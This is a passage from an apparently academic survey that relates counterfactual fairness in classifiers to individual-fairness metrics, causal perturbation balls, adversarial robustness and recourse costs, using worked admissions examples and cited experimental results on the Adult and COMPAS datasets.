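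Another response is to drop modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* uses backtracking counterfactuals, which keep all the equations and trace a different group membership back to different background factors. This removes the need to intervene on race alone, but the auditor must decide which background differences to consider.

Auditors can also intervene on something narrower than race, such as perceived race. In his thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) observes that many documented cases of bias concern perceived group membership. In one randomized study in India, teachers gave lower marks to exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children. The researchers only had to change what the teachers believed about a child's caste, not imagine the child in a different caste. Mossé and colleagues doubt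 that substituting perceived race solves the philosophical problem, but the experiment is possible and its result is clear. The word and name swaps used to test language models are similar, because they change only the text.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) takes a similarly narrow approach. Its method neutralizes the features that act as proxies for a protected attribute and checks whether a particular hiring decision changes. The auditor must be able to run the system on altered applications, but doesn't need a causal model.

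These tests avoid most of the disputed assumptions because they check for less. They change only the perceived group, so, like an attribute flip, they can't show whether P passes on the two points that group 1 gains from better schools.

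## Why treat counterfactual unfairness as a question of perturbation radius?

An audit that compares people with their neighbors depends on who counts as similar. *Individual fairness*, the requirement that similar people get similar predictions, defines similarity using a distance called a fair metric. A fairness test is then much like a robustness test, since it checks whether the prediction changes for anyone within a certain radius of a person. If the metric places counterfactual twins at distance zero, counterfactual unfairness is a failure of robustness at radius zero.

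### Similar people, similar predictions

The definition comes from *Fairness Through Awareness*, where a classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes. The classifier is individually fair if every pair of people x and y satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d is the fair metric and D measures the difference between two distributions. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. For accept-or-reject decisions, D can be the difference in the chance of acceptance. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may be 50% and 60%, but not 50% and 70%.

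A sharp threshold makes this hard to satisfy. P accepts an applicant with a score of 6 and rejects one with 5.9, so their chances of acceptance differ by 1 although they are nearly identical. A fair rule would need a lottery near the threshold. For example, if each point of test score counts as a distance of 0.5, the chance of acceptance could rise steadily from 0 at a score of 5 to 1 at a score of 7.

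*Fairness Through Awareness* expects a regulator or a civil rights organization to propose the metric, which should be public and open to revision. It acknowledges that justifying access to such a metric is one of the hardest parts of the framework. Two of its footnotes are relevant to causal twins. One allows different people to be at distance zero, which requires them to have identical chances. The other compares adjusting a metric to how some college admissions offices add points to disadvantaged students' entrance exam scores. Q similarly subtracts two points from group 1's scores.

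### The same test with a different metric

John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, use a version with an input radius ε and an output tolerance δ:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ.

(Some later papers swap ε and δ.) For a classifier, δ is set so that the label must not change. Everyone within ε of x must then get the same label as x, which is the definition of local robustness with the fair metric in place of the usual norm.

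A robustness test usually concerns one input, while individual fairness has to hold around every possible person, which John and colleagues call global robustness. If scores are continuous, no classifier that accepts some people and rejects others can meet this requirement exactly, because two applicants on either side of the threshold can always be within ε of each other. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, define a local version that applies to one person at a time. They also note that the global version constrains decisions about people who don't exist, such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan.

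John and colleagues give each feature, or group of features, its own threshold for how much it can change. Using the same threshold for every feature gives an ordinary ℓ∞ robustness test. Allowing any change to the protected attribute and none to the other features gives the attribute-flip test. The same test therefore covers both robustness and attribute-flip invariance, depending on the thresholds.

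However, no setting of these thresholds isolates the causal twin. The applicant with A = 0 and X = 5 has a twin with A = 1 and X = 7, so the test has to allow X to change by two points. But it then also includes members of group 0 with scores of 3 and 7, whose values of U are very different from the applicant's.

Weighted distances have the same problem. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, start with a model and look for the tightest metric under which it is fair, so that people can debate whether that metric is reasonable. For a linear score, they prove that the tightest weighted metric multiplies the change in each feature by the size of its coefficient and adds the results. For Q's score, X - 2A, this puts the applicant and the twin 2 + 2 = 4 apart, even though Q gives them the same score. The changes in group and test score cancel out in Q's score, but the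 metric adds their weighted sizes.

### A metric that places twins together

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) illustrates what goes wrong when a metric ignores causes. Gender G is 1 for men and 0 for women, education is E = G + U₁, and income is I = G + 2E + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are background factors. Two people count as similar if their differences in education and income add up to less than 0.1. Consider a man with E = 1 and I = 1. If U₁ rises by 0.05, his education rises by 0.05 and his income by 0.1, and the total change of 0.15 means he no longer counts as similar to how he was before. His counterfactual twin, a woman with his original background factors, has E = 0 and I = -2, which puts her at a distance of 4 from him.

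The solution is to measure distance between background factors. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, build such a metric and the ball around a person as follows:

1. Convert the person's record to background factors, but keep the protected attribute itself. In the admissions example, (A, X) becomes (A, U), where U = X - 2A.
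2. Set the distance between any two values of the protected attribute to zero.
3. Measure the distance between two people by their remaining background factors, here |U - U′|.
4. Find every combination of A and U within the radius ε, and use the causal equations to convert these back to ordinary records.

The table compares the applicant with A = 0 and X = 5 with three other records.

| Other record | Difference in test score | Causal distance |
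|---|---|---|
| A = 0, X = 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1, X = 5 (attribute flip) | 0 | 2 |
| A = 1, X = 7 (causal twin) | 2 | 0 |

Step 1 keeps the protected attribute because it may have its own causes, and an intervention can set it to a value those causes would never produce. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) gives an example with a variable V₁ that is -1 or 1, and a protected attribute that equals either V₁ or 0. When V₁ is 1, setting the attribute to -1 creates a combination that no set of background factors can generate, so a metric defined only on background factors could not assign it a distance.

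Step 2 puts the twin inside the ball, however small the radius, because it counts a difference in group as a distance of zero. If we counted it as a distance of 1 and combined it with the difference in U by the Pythagorean theorem, a ball of radius 0.5 would contain nobody from the other group. A ball of radius 1.25 would contain the twin and anyone else in the other group whose U is within 0.75 points of the twin's, since 1.25² - 1² = 0.75².

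The 2024 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues shows that a metric that places twins at distance zero can depend only on the background factors. By the triangle inequality, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so replacing a person with their twin doesn't change their distance to anyone else. We can therefore replace any two people with their versions in group 0, which can differ only in their background factors, and the distance between them stays the same. The metric's designer still has to choose how much each background factor counts.

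### What the ball contains

For the applicant with a score of 5, a causal ball of radius 0.5 contains members of group 0 with scores from 4.5 to 5.5 and members of group 1 with scores from 6.5 to 7.5. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, in general, a person's causal ball is the union of small balls around the person and each of their twins. If the record contains other categorical features, such as occupation, the radius must be too small to reach a different category. A person and their twins all have the same causal ball.

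As the radius shrinks to zero, each ball shrinks to its center, leaving only the set of twins. For predictions that follow directly from the record, counterfactual fairness is therefore the zero-radius case of the new test.

If a classifier treats everyone in the ball alike, it is both counterfactually fair to the person and locally robust. The first part follows because the twins are in the ball at distance zero, and the second because the ball also contains small changes within the person's own group. Neither property is enough on its own:

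- P rejects every score from 4.5 to 5.5 and accepts every score from 6.5 to 7.5. It is locally robust around both the applicant and the twin, but it treats them differently.
- Q is counterfactually fair, but it fails the test at a radius of 0.5 for a member of group 0 with a score of 4.1, who is only 0.1 points above its threshold.

The earlier paper *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest version of the claim, describing individual fairness as a special case of adversarial robustness. It studies recourse, which is advice about what a rejected person could change to be accepted. Under P, someone in group 0 with U = 3 scores 3 and needs three more points. Their twin in group 1 scores 5 and needs only one, so the advice is unequal.

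If the advice has to work for everyone in the causal ball, both twins are told to gain three points, which is what the worse-off twin needs, because even a tiny ball contains them both. The inequality disappears, but only because the twin in group 1 is told to gain two points more than necessary. In the paper's simulations, this kind of advice had no gap between twins for any classifier, which follows from how it is constructed.

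### Where a radius appears in the linear case

P is unfair exactly to the people whose U is at least 4 and below 6. In terms of test scores, there are two cases:

- In group 0, these people score at least 4 but less than 6. P rejects them, but would accept their twins, who score two points higher.
- In group 1, they score at least 6 but less than 8. P accepts them, but would reject their twins, who score two points lower.

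So P is unfair to people on the relevant side of the decision boundary and within two points of it. Two points is also the causal effect of group membership on the score.

Ehyaei and colleagues derive this band for any linear classifier and linear causal model with a two-valued protected attribute. The classifier multiplies each variable by a weight and compares the total with a threshold. Let w be the list of weights, and let F₁ be the list of how much each variable, including the protected attribute itself, changes when that attribute rises from 0 to 1. A person's total differs from their twin's by w · F₁, the sum of each weight times the corresponding change. In the admissions example, F₁ = (1, 2) for (A, X). P has weights (0, 1), so w · F₁ = 2. Q has weights (-2, 1), so w · F₁ = -2 + 2 = 0, and Q has no band.

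With several features, the width of the band depends on the net effect of changing group. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ = 2A + U₁ and X₂ = A - X₁ + U₂, and the classifier accepts if X₁ + X₂ is at least 5. Moving from group 0 to group 1 raises X₁ by 2 and lowers X₂ by 1, so the total rises by 1. The unfair band covers people whose totals are within 1 of the threshold. A total 1 away from the threshold is a straight-line distance of about 0.71 from the boundary, because X₁ and X₂ can both move toward it at once.

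Whether a person is treated unfairly also depends on their side of the boundary. The earlier recourse paper by Ehyaei and colleagues describes the unfair area as a symmetric strip around the boundary. For P, that strip would include a member of group 0 with a score of 7, whose twin has a score of 9. P accepts both, so neither is treated unfairly. The later paper adds the condition about sides, which excludes this person.

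If a classifier ignores the protected attribute and the twins' scores differ by at most two points, then local robustness at a radius of two points guarantees the same decision for the twin. An auditor who knows that the causal effect is at most two points could therefore clear everyone more than two points from P's threshold without computing any counterfactuals. Failing the robustness test would not prove that the twin gets a different decision, as the person with a score of 7 shows.

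### Does a fair linear classifier have to avoid descendants?

Ehyaei and colleagues conclude from the formula for the band that a linear classifier can be counterfactually fair only if w · F₁ = 0. They add that such a classifier uses only variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute. The recourse paper makes the same comment.

The comment is wrong if it refers to the classifier's inputs. Q is already a counterexample, and their own example provides an even clearer one. A classifier that thresholds X₁ + 2X₂ uses two descendants and never receives A. Moving to group 1 adds 2 through X₁ and subtracts 2 through 2X₂, and substituting the equations gives

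X₁ + 2X₂ = 2U₂ - U₁,

which does not contain A at all. What w · F₁ = 0 does guarantee is that the total depends only on background factors other than the protected attribute's own.

The condition is also slightly too strict, because it is sufficient but necessary only if some people can fall inside the band. If nobody had a U of at least 4 and below 6, P would give every person the same decision as their twin, even though w · F₁ = 2. With the normally distributed background factors in the paper's examples, some people always fall inside the band.

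### One scale for severity

Treating twins as part of a ball lets an auditor report a classifier's unfairness and fragility on the same scale. Wicker and colleagues define the violation for a person as the largest change in output anywhere in the ball. With the test score that P uses, the largest change for the applicant at 5 within a radius of ε is 2 + ε, because the ball extends to 7 + ε in group 1. With Q's score, X - 2A, it is ε. The 2 measures the effect of group membership, and the ε measures ordinary sensitivity.

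Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a predictor's average loss on a dataset. They consider how large the loss could become if an adversary altered people's records, moving them an average causal distance of at most ε. Replacing someone with their twin counts as zero distance. For linear causal models and several standard loss functions, the worst-case loss is the average loss at each person's worst twin plus ε times a measure of the predictor's sensitivity to the background factors. (For some of these functions, a root and a power are also applied.) When the radius ε is zero, only the part due to twins remains.

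For decisions, Ehyaei and colleagues use the unfair area indicator, the share of people whose causal ball contains someone with a different prediction. Suppose again that U is 3, 4, 5 or 6, with a quarter of each group at each value.

| Radius | Unfair area for P | Unfair area for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

The first row shows the flip rate with causal twins. The later rows also count people who are merely close to a threshold, so an auditor needs the first row to distinguish counterfactual unfairness from sensitivity near the threshold.

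On real data, most of the unfair area can come from the counterfactual twins alone, without any perturbation. Ehyaei and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. The unfair area was 21% in both datasets at a radius of 0.05, and still 18% in Adult and 17% in COMPAS at a radius of zero. Only 4% of people in each dataset failed a robustness test that used a radius of 0.05 but left sex unchanged. These figures depend on the causal models used to compute the twins.

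### Room for error in the twins

A ball with a positive radius also tolerates some error in the causal model. Suppose the auditor again estimates the effect of group membership as 1.5 points instead of 2. The applicant with a score of 5 then has a fitted twin at 6.5 instead of 7. A ball of radius 0.5 around the fitted twin runs from 6 to 7, so it contains the true twin. If a classifier gives everyone in that ball the same decision as the applicant, it is also fair to the applicant under the true model.

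This protects against passing an unfair classifier but not against failing a fair one. With the same wrong estimate, Q still appears unfair to a member of group 0 with a score of 4, and enlarging the ball can't change that.

There is some experimental evidence that imperfect twins are still useful. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies predictors that return a set of plausible answers and tries to make the sets similar for twins. In tests on synthetic and law-school data, the researchers added random noise to the background factors before generating the twins. At every noise level, their methods produced smaller differences between twins' sets than a standard method that ignored fairness. The experiment did not use a causal ball, so it supports tolerating noisy twins in general rather than any particular radius.

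The metric can also be estimated, but the 2024 paper proves that it can't be learned from ordinary data unless the causal equations are known, for the same reason that no data could rule out the reversed admissions model. That paper proposes learning the metric from pairs of people whose similarity has been labeled. The 2025 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues shows that if the error in an estimated metric shrinks as the dataset grows, a predictor trained with that metric approaches the best achievable worst-case loss.

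The quality of those labels matters a lot. In a test on the Adult data, a neural network predicted whether two records were within a causal distance of 0.1. It was right 95% of the time after training on exact distances, 82% after training on labels of "close" or "not close", and 62% after training on comparisons of which of two records was closer to a third. These labels came from a causal model specified in advance, and human judges would probably be less consistent.

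### Protected attributes with many values

An attribute flip is easy to define when there are two groups, but some protected attributes, such as age or skin tone, vary continuously. Suppose A can be any number from 0 to 1. The applicant with A = 0 and X = 5 has a twin for every value of A, with a score of 5 + 2A. These twins form a line, and P changes its decision along it at A = 0.5, where the score reaches 6. The causal ball of radius 0.5 is a strip that extends half a point on either side of the line. With more features, the strip becomes a cylinder with the twins along its axis, as described in the 2024 paper by Ehyaei and colleagues.

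The same definition covers both cases, and the auditor doesn't have to choose a single value to flip to. If the attribute had no upper or lower limit, a large enough change in it would move a twin across the threshold, even if its net effect on a linear score were tiny. The 2025 paper finds that the worst-case loss for such an attribute is finite only if the net effect is exactly zero.

### Using existing robustness tools

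Researchers have spent years building tools that search for label changes inside a ball or prove that there are none. The causal ball allows an auditor to reuse them. For the applicant with U = 5 and a radius of 0.5, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Attach the causal equation to the front of the classifier, so that the combined program takes A and U as inputs and computes X = U + 2A itself.
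2. Set A = 0 and use a standard verifier to check that the label stays the same for every U from 4.5 to 5.5.
3. Do the same with A = 1.
4. Check that the two labels match.

P passes steps 2 and 3 but fails step 4, because it rejects everyone in the first range and accepts everyone in the second. Q passes all four.

Wicker and colleagues use a related shortcut for fair metrics in general. They enclose the ball in a box, which gives each feature its own range, and apply fast methods developed for proving robustness. A proof for the box also covers the ball inside it, but the box can be much larger than the ball. A box drawn around the applicant's record and the twin's would also contain the attribute flip, A = 1 and X = 5, which Q rejects. Q would therefore fail this check despite being fair to the applicant. Converting the records to background factors first helps avoid this problem.

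Yeom and Fredrikson adapt randomized smoothing, a defense against adversarial examples. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times and reports how often the original classifier returns each label. They prove that, for any chosen weighted metric, suitable noise makes the smoothed classifier satisfy the Lipschitz condition. If each point of test score counts as a distance of 0.05, twins two points apart can differ in their chance of acceptance by at most 10 percentage points. For P, the applicant's chance becomes 45% and the twin's 55%. Smoothing reduces accuracy, since someone with a score of 8 would have only a 59% chance of acceptance.

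Other tools build the requirement into training. Ehyaei and colleagues penalize a classifier for errors on twins and for sensitivity to small changes. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) trains neural networks that come with a formal proof of individual fairness for all inputs.

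## What speaks against the radius account?

Counterfactual fairness is a special case of robustness only because of how distance is defined in the causal ball. Under an ordinary measure, such as the change in a test score, a decision can have either property without the other.

### Robust but unfair, fair but fragile

P rejects an applicant in group 0 with a score of 4.5. This rejection is locally robust at a radius of 1, yet P accepts the applicant's twin. Q rejects an applicant in group 0 with a score of 3.99 and also rejects their twin, but 0.01 more points would get either of them accepted.

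A decision rule can be locally robust at every input and counterfactually unfair to every applicant. Suppose an institution accepts everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0, and the auditor counts a change of group as a distance of 1. For any radius below 1, all inputs within that distance of an applicant belong to the same group and receive the same decision, but changing the applicant's group would reverse it.

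A defender of the radius account can reply that these radii are too small. If a classifier gives the same decision to everyone in a ball wide enough to contain a person's twin, then the classifier is fair to that person. That is true, but the ball also contains many other people, who would all have to get the same decision.

### A ball wide enough to reach the twin

Suppose again that U is 3, 4, 5 or 6, with a quarter of each group at each value. Twins' scores differ by two points, so an auditor keeps the group fixed and checks whether any score change of up to two points would alter an applicant's decision.

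| Classifier | Applicants who fail at radius 2 | Applicants treated differently from their twin |
|---|---|---|
| P | 75% | 50% |
| Q | 75% | 0% |

The test flags everyone P treats unfairly, but it gives P and Q the same result. A person's twin lies in only one direction, two points higher for group 0 and two points lower for group 1, while the ball extends in both directions and includes people with different values of U. An institution that selects on U should be free to treat those people differently.

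Sometimes no single radius is wide enough to reach everyone's twin. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person's income relative to the average is X = 2U in group 0 and X = U in group 1, where U is normally distributed. Twins' incomes therefore differ by the size of U, which has no upper limit. Yet a rule that accepts everyone with a positive X is counterfactually fair, because doubling or halving a number doesn't change its sign.

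The obvious reply is to change the metric so that twins are close together and people with different values of U are not.

### The metric does the work

The causal metric sets the distance between groups to zero and measures everything else by background factors. Ehyaei and colleagues define a protected attribute as one whose values are at distance zero from each other. They call an attribute "partially protected" if only some of its values are at distance zero, as when a metric treats two nationalities as equivalent but not a third. The moral judgment that group membership shouldn't matter is therefore an input to the metric. Another input is the causal judgment that X = U + 2A, which is needed to calculate U.

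Any rule of equal treatment can be rewritten as robustness at radius zero. Such a rule divides people into sets that deserve the same decision, so we can define the distance between two people as 0 if they belong to the same set and 1 otherwise. If the sets consist of attribute flips, P passes at radius zero and Q fails, but the results reverse if the sets consist of causal twins. The radius is the same in both tests, so it can't explain the difference.

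The best reply is that ordinary robustness tests depend on judgments too. An engineer who tests an image classifier inside a small ℓ∞ ball assumes that such changes don't alter the correct label, and nothing in the mathematics requires ℓ∞ rather than ℓ0. The moral content of the causal metric therefore doesn't disqualify it. But its judgments are harder to check than the engineer's, because nobody can observe an applicant's counterfactual twin, while anyone can see that an altered photograph still shows a cat.

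A positive radius also adds a requirement unrelated to the protected attribute. Ehyaei and colleagues describe how to repair a classifier without retraining it, by accepting the people it rejects whose twins it accepts. For P, these are the members of group 0 who score at least 4 but less than 6. Accepting them turns P into Q and removes the counterfactual unfairness, but an applicant with 3.99 still gets a different decision from one with 4.00. They acknowledge that this repair is not enough to meet their combined criterion, and their training penalty weights twins and small changes separately.

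The opposite repair would reject the members of group 1 who score at least 6 but less than 8. Twins would again get equal decisions, and the threshold would again be sharp.

### Robustness cannot hold everywhere

Q gives every possible applicant the same decision as their twin. No classifier can offer a comparable guarantee of robustness if its inputs vary continuously and it ever changes its answer. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove this for any positive radius ε, however small. A simple version of the argument runs as follows:

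1. Take one input that the classifier accepts and one that it rejects.
2. Draw a straight line between them and move along it in steps shorter than ε.
3. The decision must change at some step, because it differs at the two ends.
4. The inputs before and after that step are less than ε apart but have different labels, so local robustness fails at both.

The argument applies only if the input space is connected, meaning that a continuous path of possible inputs links any two inputs. It therefore does not apply to the rule that accepts only group 1, because no continuous path leads from one group to the other.

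The path would also break if test scores were whole numbers. P would be robust everywhere at any radius below 1, because the ball around each score would contain no other scores. At a radius of 1, P would again not be robust everywhere, because scores of 5 and 6 get different decisions.

Adding even a small radius to a fairness test can make it impossible to pass. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, present a common definition of global fairness, which requires the same label for any two people who differ in the protected attribute and whose other features differ by at most ε. With ε = 0, this is attribute-flip invariance, and P satisfies it. With ε = 0.2, P fails, because it rejects a member of group 0 with a score of 5.9 and accepts a member of group 1 with a score of 6.1. P makes no use of A, so the failure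 comes from its threshold.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that nobody can certify the robustness of such classifiers. They illustrate this with a classifier fitted to five numbers, whose decision boundary is at about 0.695. The nearest training point is 0.7, so someone who checked only the training data would declare the classifier robust at any radius below 0.0054. At the boundary, however, it is not robust at any radius. Their conclusion applies to claims about every possible input, but a proof for the ball around one applicant is still valid for that applicant.

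One way around the impossibility is to let the classifier abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) requires only that two inputs within ε of each other never receive different labels, and it counts an abstention as compatible with any label. With ε = 0.5, P could abstain for scores from 5.75 to 6.25. But an applicant in group 0 with a score of 6 would then get no decision, while their twin with a score of 8 would be accepted, so the abstentions would also need to be tested for fairness. Q could abstain whenever X - 2A is between 3.75 and 4.25, which would affect twins equally.

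Athavale and colleagues instead apply the requirement only when the classifier is confident about at least one of the two inputs. This exemption makes sense for robustness, since somebody will always be near the boundary and a good classifier should be unsure there, but it would suit counterfactual fairness poorly. Suppose P estimated the probability of acceptance as 1/(1 + e^(6 - X)), and the auditor counted only decisions with more than 90% confidence. P reaches that level only for scores more than 2.2 points from the threshold. Twins are two points apart, so no confident decision would flip. P would pass the test despite treating half of all applicants differently from their twins, because the test would leave out people near the threshold, to whom the extra two points matter most.

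A defender of the radius account can accept all this, because the impossibility arises at every positive radius but the account places counterfactual fairness at radius zero. However, robustness research is about positive radii, so the property that Q satisfies is very different from what engineers usually mean by robustness.

### Small changes that should matter

A robustness test assumes that the correct answer is the same throughout the ball. Asymmetric counterfactuals break this assumption, as when replacing "gay" with "straight" removes an insult. Inserting "not" into a film review also breaks it. If the auditor measures distance in words, each of these one-word edits is the smallest possible change, so any radius that allows harmless substitutions also allows them.

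The auditor can exclude such edits by hand. Izza and Marques-Silva give a version of local robustness that considers only inputs meeting stated constraints, and a similar constraint could require edits to preserve the correct answer. Deciding which edits qualify is again a judgment about the metric, not the radius.

Counterfactual fairness shares this problem with robustness. Its original causal definition also requires equal predictions for twins when group membership changes the outcome being predicted, as when prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to default on loans.

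### How far each group is from the boundary

Researchers also compare how far different groups are from the decision boundary. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) says a classifier has robustness bias if members of one group are significantly closer to or farther from the boundary than everyone else. For each group and each distance τ, the paper calculates the share of members who are classified correctly and are more than τ from the boundary. If a group's share falls quickly as τ grows, noise or an attack can more easily change how its members are classified.

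Accuracy doesn't reveal this bias. In one illustration, a classifier labels everyone correctly, but an attack of a given size could change the labels of 70% of one group and only 30% of another. A different boundary, also perfectly accurate, exposes 30% of each group.

Calculating the exact distance to a deep neural network's decision boundary is impractical, so Nanda and colleagues estimate it from both sides. A successful adversarial attack gives an upper bound, because the boundary must lie between the original image and the altered one. Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, but only with high probability and, strictly, only for the smoothed classifier. To check these estimates, they used a simple model whose distances they could calculate exactly, and tested whether each method could tell if each of 151 subsets of the data was more or less robust than the rest. Two attack methods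 were each right 125 times and smoothing was right 101 times, while guessing would be right about half the time. The attacks therefore seem to be the better guide.

Nanda and colleagues then tested standard image networks on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, where the task was to predict a person's age group. In every network, predictions tended to be less robust for photos of Black people than for the others, and more robust for photos of Asian people. In one case, a change of the same size altered the prediction for a Black woman but not for a white man. They consider predicting age from a face a flawed task and use it only to illustrate the bias. Their measure also partly reflects ordinary accuracy, because it counts only correctly classified photos, so a group with more errors starts with a lower share even at τ = 0.

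### Counterfactual explanations and the cost of recourse

For a rejected person, distance from the boundary instead measures how much they would have to change to be accepted. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that gets a different prediction. For the applicant with a score of 5, P's explanation would be "you would have been accepted with a score of 6".

A counterfactual explanation differs from the counterfactual in counterfactual fairness. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, note that their counterfactuals involve no causal assumptions. The search for an explanation starts with the desired decision, whereas the fairness test starts with a change of group. An explanation therefore always has a different prediction from the original, while a twin has a different prediction only if the classifier is unfair to that person. For example, an applicant in group 0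 with a score of 3 has an explanation with a score of 4, which Q accepts, and a twin in the other group with a score of 5, which Q rejects.

Counterfactual explanations are closer to adversarial examples. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) point out that the nearest accepted input may be implausible, and that two similar applicants may get very different advice. They prove that, for a linear classifier with d features, adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each feature moves the nearest explanation by an expected squared distance of d - 1, or 19 for 20 features. With one feature, the explanation does not move at all, which is why everyone gets the same advice from P, to reach 6.

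CERTIFAI searches for these explanations by generating candidate inputs with a different prediction and repeatedly recombining the closest ones. The average distance between inputs and their explanations, taken over all inputs, serves as a robustness score, where higher is better, but the same average within a group is called the group's burden and counts as worse when it is higher. Among people with an unfavorable prediction on the Adult census data, the burden was greater for Black people and those recorded as "Other" than for the remaining racial groups.

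*FaiR-N* (Sharma, Gee and colleagues, 2020) trains neural networks to equalize this burden. An ordinary network trained on Adult had a burden gap of 0.68 between men and women, as measured by CERTIFAI. FaiR-N reduced it to 0.06, while accuracy fell only from 82% to 81%. The gap in true positive rates also fell, from 34 percentage points to 4.

Some of that second improvement is expected from the design. The training loss assigns accepted people a distance of zero, so a group with more rejections has a higher average even if its rejected members are no farther from the boundary. Sharma, Gee and colleagues describe their measure as a graded version of demographic parity and show that no formal guarantee connects it to fairness criteria based on error rates. A perfectly accurate classifier can still leave rejected women farther from the boundary than rejected men.

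The method also pushes the decision boundary away from everyone to protect against small perturbations, which can conflict with moving it closer to rejected women. On the Adult data, moderate weights on the two goals improved both, but a heavier weight on robustness made the burden less equal.

### Equal distances, opposite decisions

Groups can be equally far from the boundary even when every decision depends on group membership. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this with an example in which a fair coin toss sets U to 0 or 1. The recorded feature X is 1 - U in group 0 and U in group 1. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 accepts people with X = 1 and rejects those with X = 0. Everyone is therefore 0.5 from the boundary, but changing a person's group while keeping U fixed would reverse their decision.

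Half of each group is accepted, and everybody is 0.5 from the boundary. The burden is the same in both groups, and an equally accurate classifier would show no robustness bias. But anyone with X = 1 would have X = 0 in the other group, and vice versa, so everyone would have received the opposite decision there.

The income example shows the converse. The rule that accepts people with above-average incomes treats all twins alike and satisfies demographic parity. But rejected people in group 0 are on average 1.6 units below the boundary, compared with 0.8 in group 1, so they need to raise their incomes twice as much. The rule can treat twins alike despite this difference because it returns only a label. If it returned a probability that rose with income, twins would get different probabilities and the rule would be counterfactually unfair.

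Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose comparing each person's cost of recourse with their twin's. This is stricter than comparing decisions, since an accepted twin has a cost of zero and a rejected person does not. They tested this on simulated data with three features, using several versions of a standard classifier. The last column gives the largest difference between a person's cost and their twin's among 100 rejected people.

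| Version | Accuracy | Gap in average distance | Largest gap between twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 0.96 | 1.63 |
| Trained for equal average distances | 68.1% | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Uses background factors | 86.5% | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Training for equal averages almost closed the gap between groups but left large differences between individuals and their twins. The version that used background factors did the reverse. Its accuracy is a best case, because the researchers gave it the true background factors, which a real institution would have to estimate.

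### The harm that unequal distances capture

A group's distance from the boundary can show disadvantages that the decisions don't. Being far from the boundary is good for accepted applicants and bad for rejected ones. With the four values of U, the applicants P rejects need two more points on average in group 0 and one more in group 1. The applicants it accepts in group 0 all score 6 and would be rejected if they lost any points, while those in group 1 have one point to spare on average. Group 0 is therefore worse off on both sides of the boundary under P. Under Q, the averages are the same in both groups.

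In the income example, nobody could complain that the decision would have been different in another group, but a person could still complain that they have to work harder than their twin to change it. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019) treats this as a separate question from the fairness of the decision, because equalizing the distances need not change who is accepted. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and likewise argued that a model can satisfy the standard criteria for fair predictions while giving unfair explanations.

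Von Kügelgen and colleagues looked for unequal recourse in the Adult data, using a classifier that did not receive sex, age or nationality. They estimated a causal model and computed advice for rejected people and their twins. In one case, the advice for the young male twin from the US was to attend professional school (recourse cost 6.2), while the advice for the young male twin from another country was to become self-employed and work 92 hours a week (recourse cost 64.2).

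Both twins were rejected, so comparing their decisions would show no difference. But the second cost comes almost entirely from raising weekly hours from 27.8 to 92, so the size of the gap depends on a scale that counts each extra hour as one unit and a professional degree as about six.

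## Do robustness training and verification deliver counterfactual fairness?

Training a classifier to withstand small changes can make it fairer, and a proof that it withstands them can also prove fairness, but in practice both depend on whether the training or proof covers people's counterfactual twins. Small changes to a person's own record usually don't produce their twin's record, so a classifier can withstand those changes and still be counterfactually unfair.

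### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches a ball around each training record for the change that most increases the classifier's loss, then adjusts the classifier to do better on the altered record. If a developer trained P this way with a radius of 0.5, the search around the applicant with A = 0 and X = 5 would cover scores from 4.5 to 5.5. It would not reach the twin's score of 7, so the training would not push P to treat the two alike.

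Ehyaei and colleagues compared adversarial training with standard training and with two methods that use their causal ball, in which a person's twins are at distance zero. Causal adversarial training runs the usual attack over the causal ball. The other method, CAPIFY, adds penalties to the ordinary loss. One penalty is the loss on the twin the classifier handles worst, and the others penalize sharp or uneven changes in the loss around the person's record.

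In the table, the unfair share is the percentage of people whose twin gets a different prediction. The fragile share is the percentage whose prediction can be changed by a shift of up to 0.05 that leaves the protected attribute the same. The protected attribute is sex in Adult and COMPAS, and the linear data are simulated.

| Data | Training | Accuracy | Unfair share | Fragile share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
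| Adult | Standard | 80% | 18% | 4% |
| Adult | Adversarial | 80% | 18% | 4% |
| Adult | Causal adversarial | 80% | 18% | 5% |
| Adult | CAPIFY | 78% | 3% | 5% |
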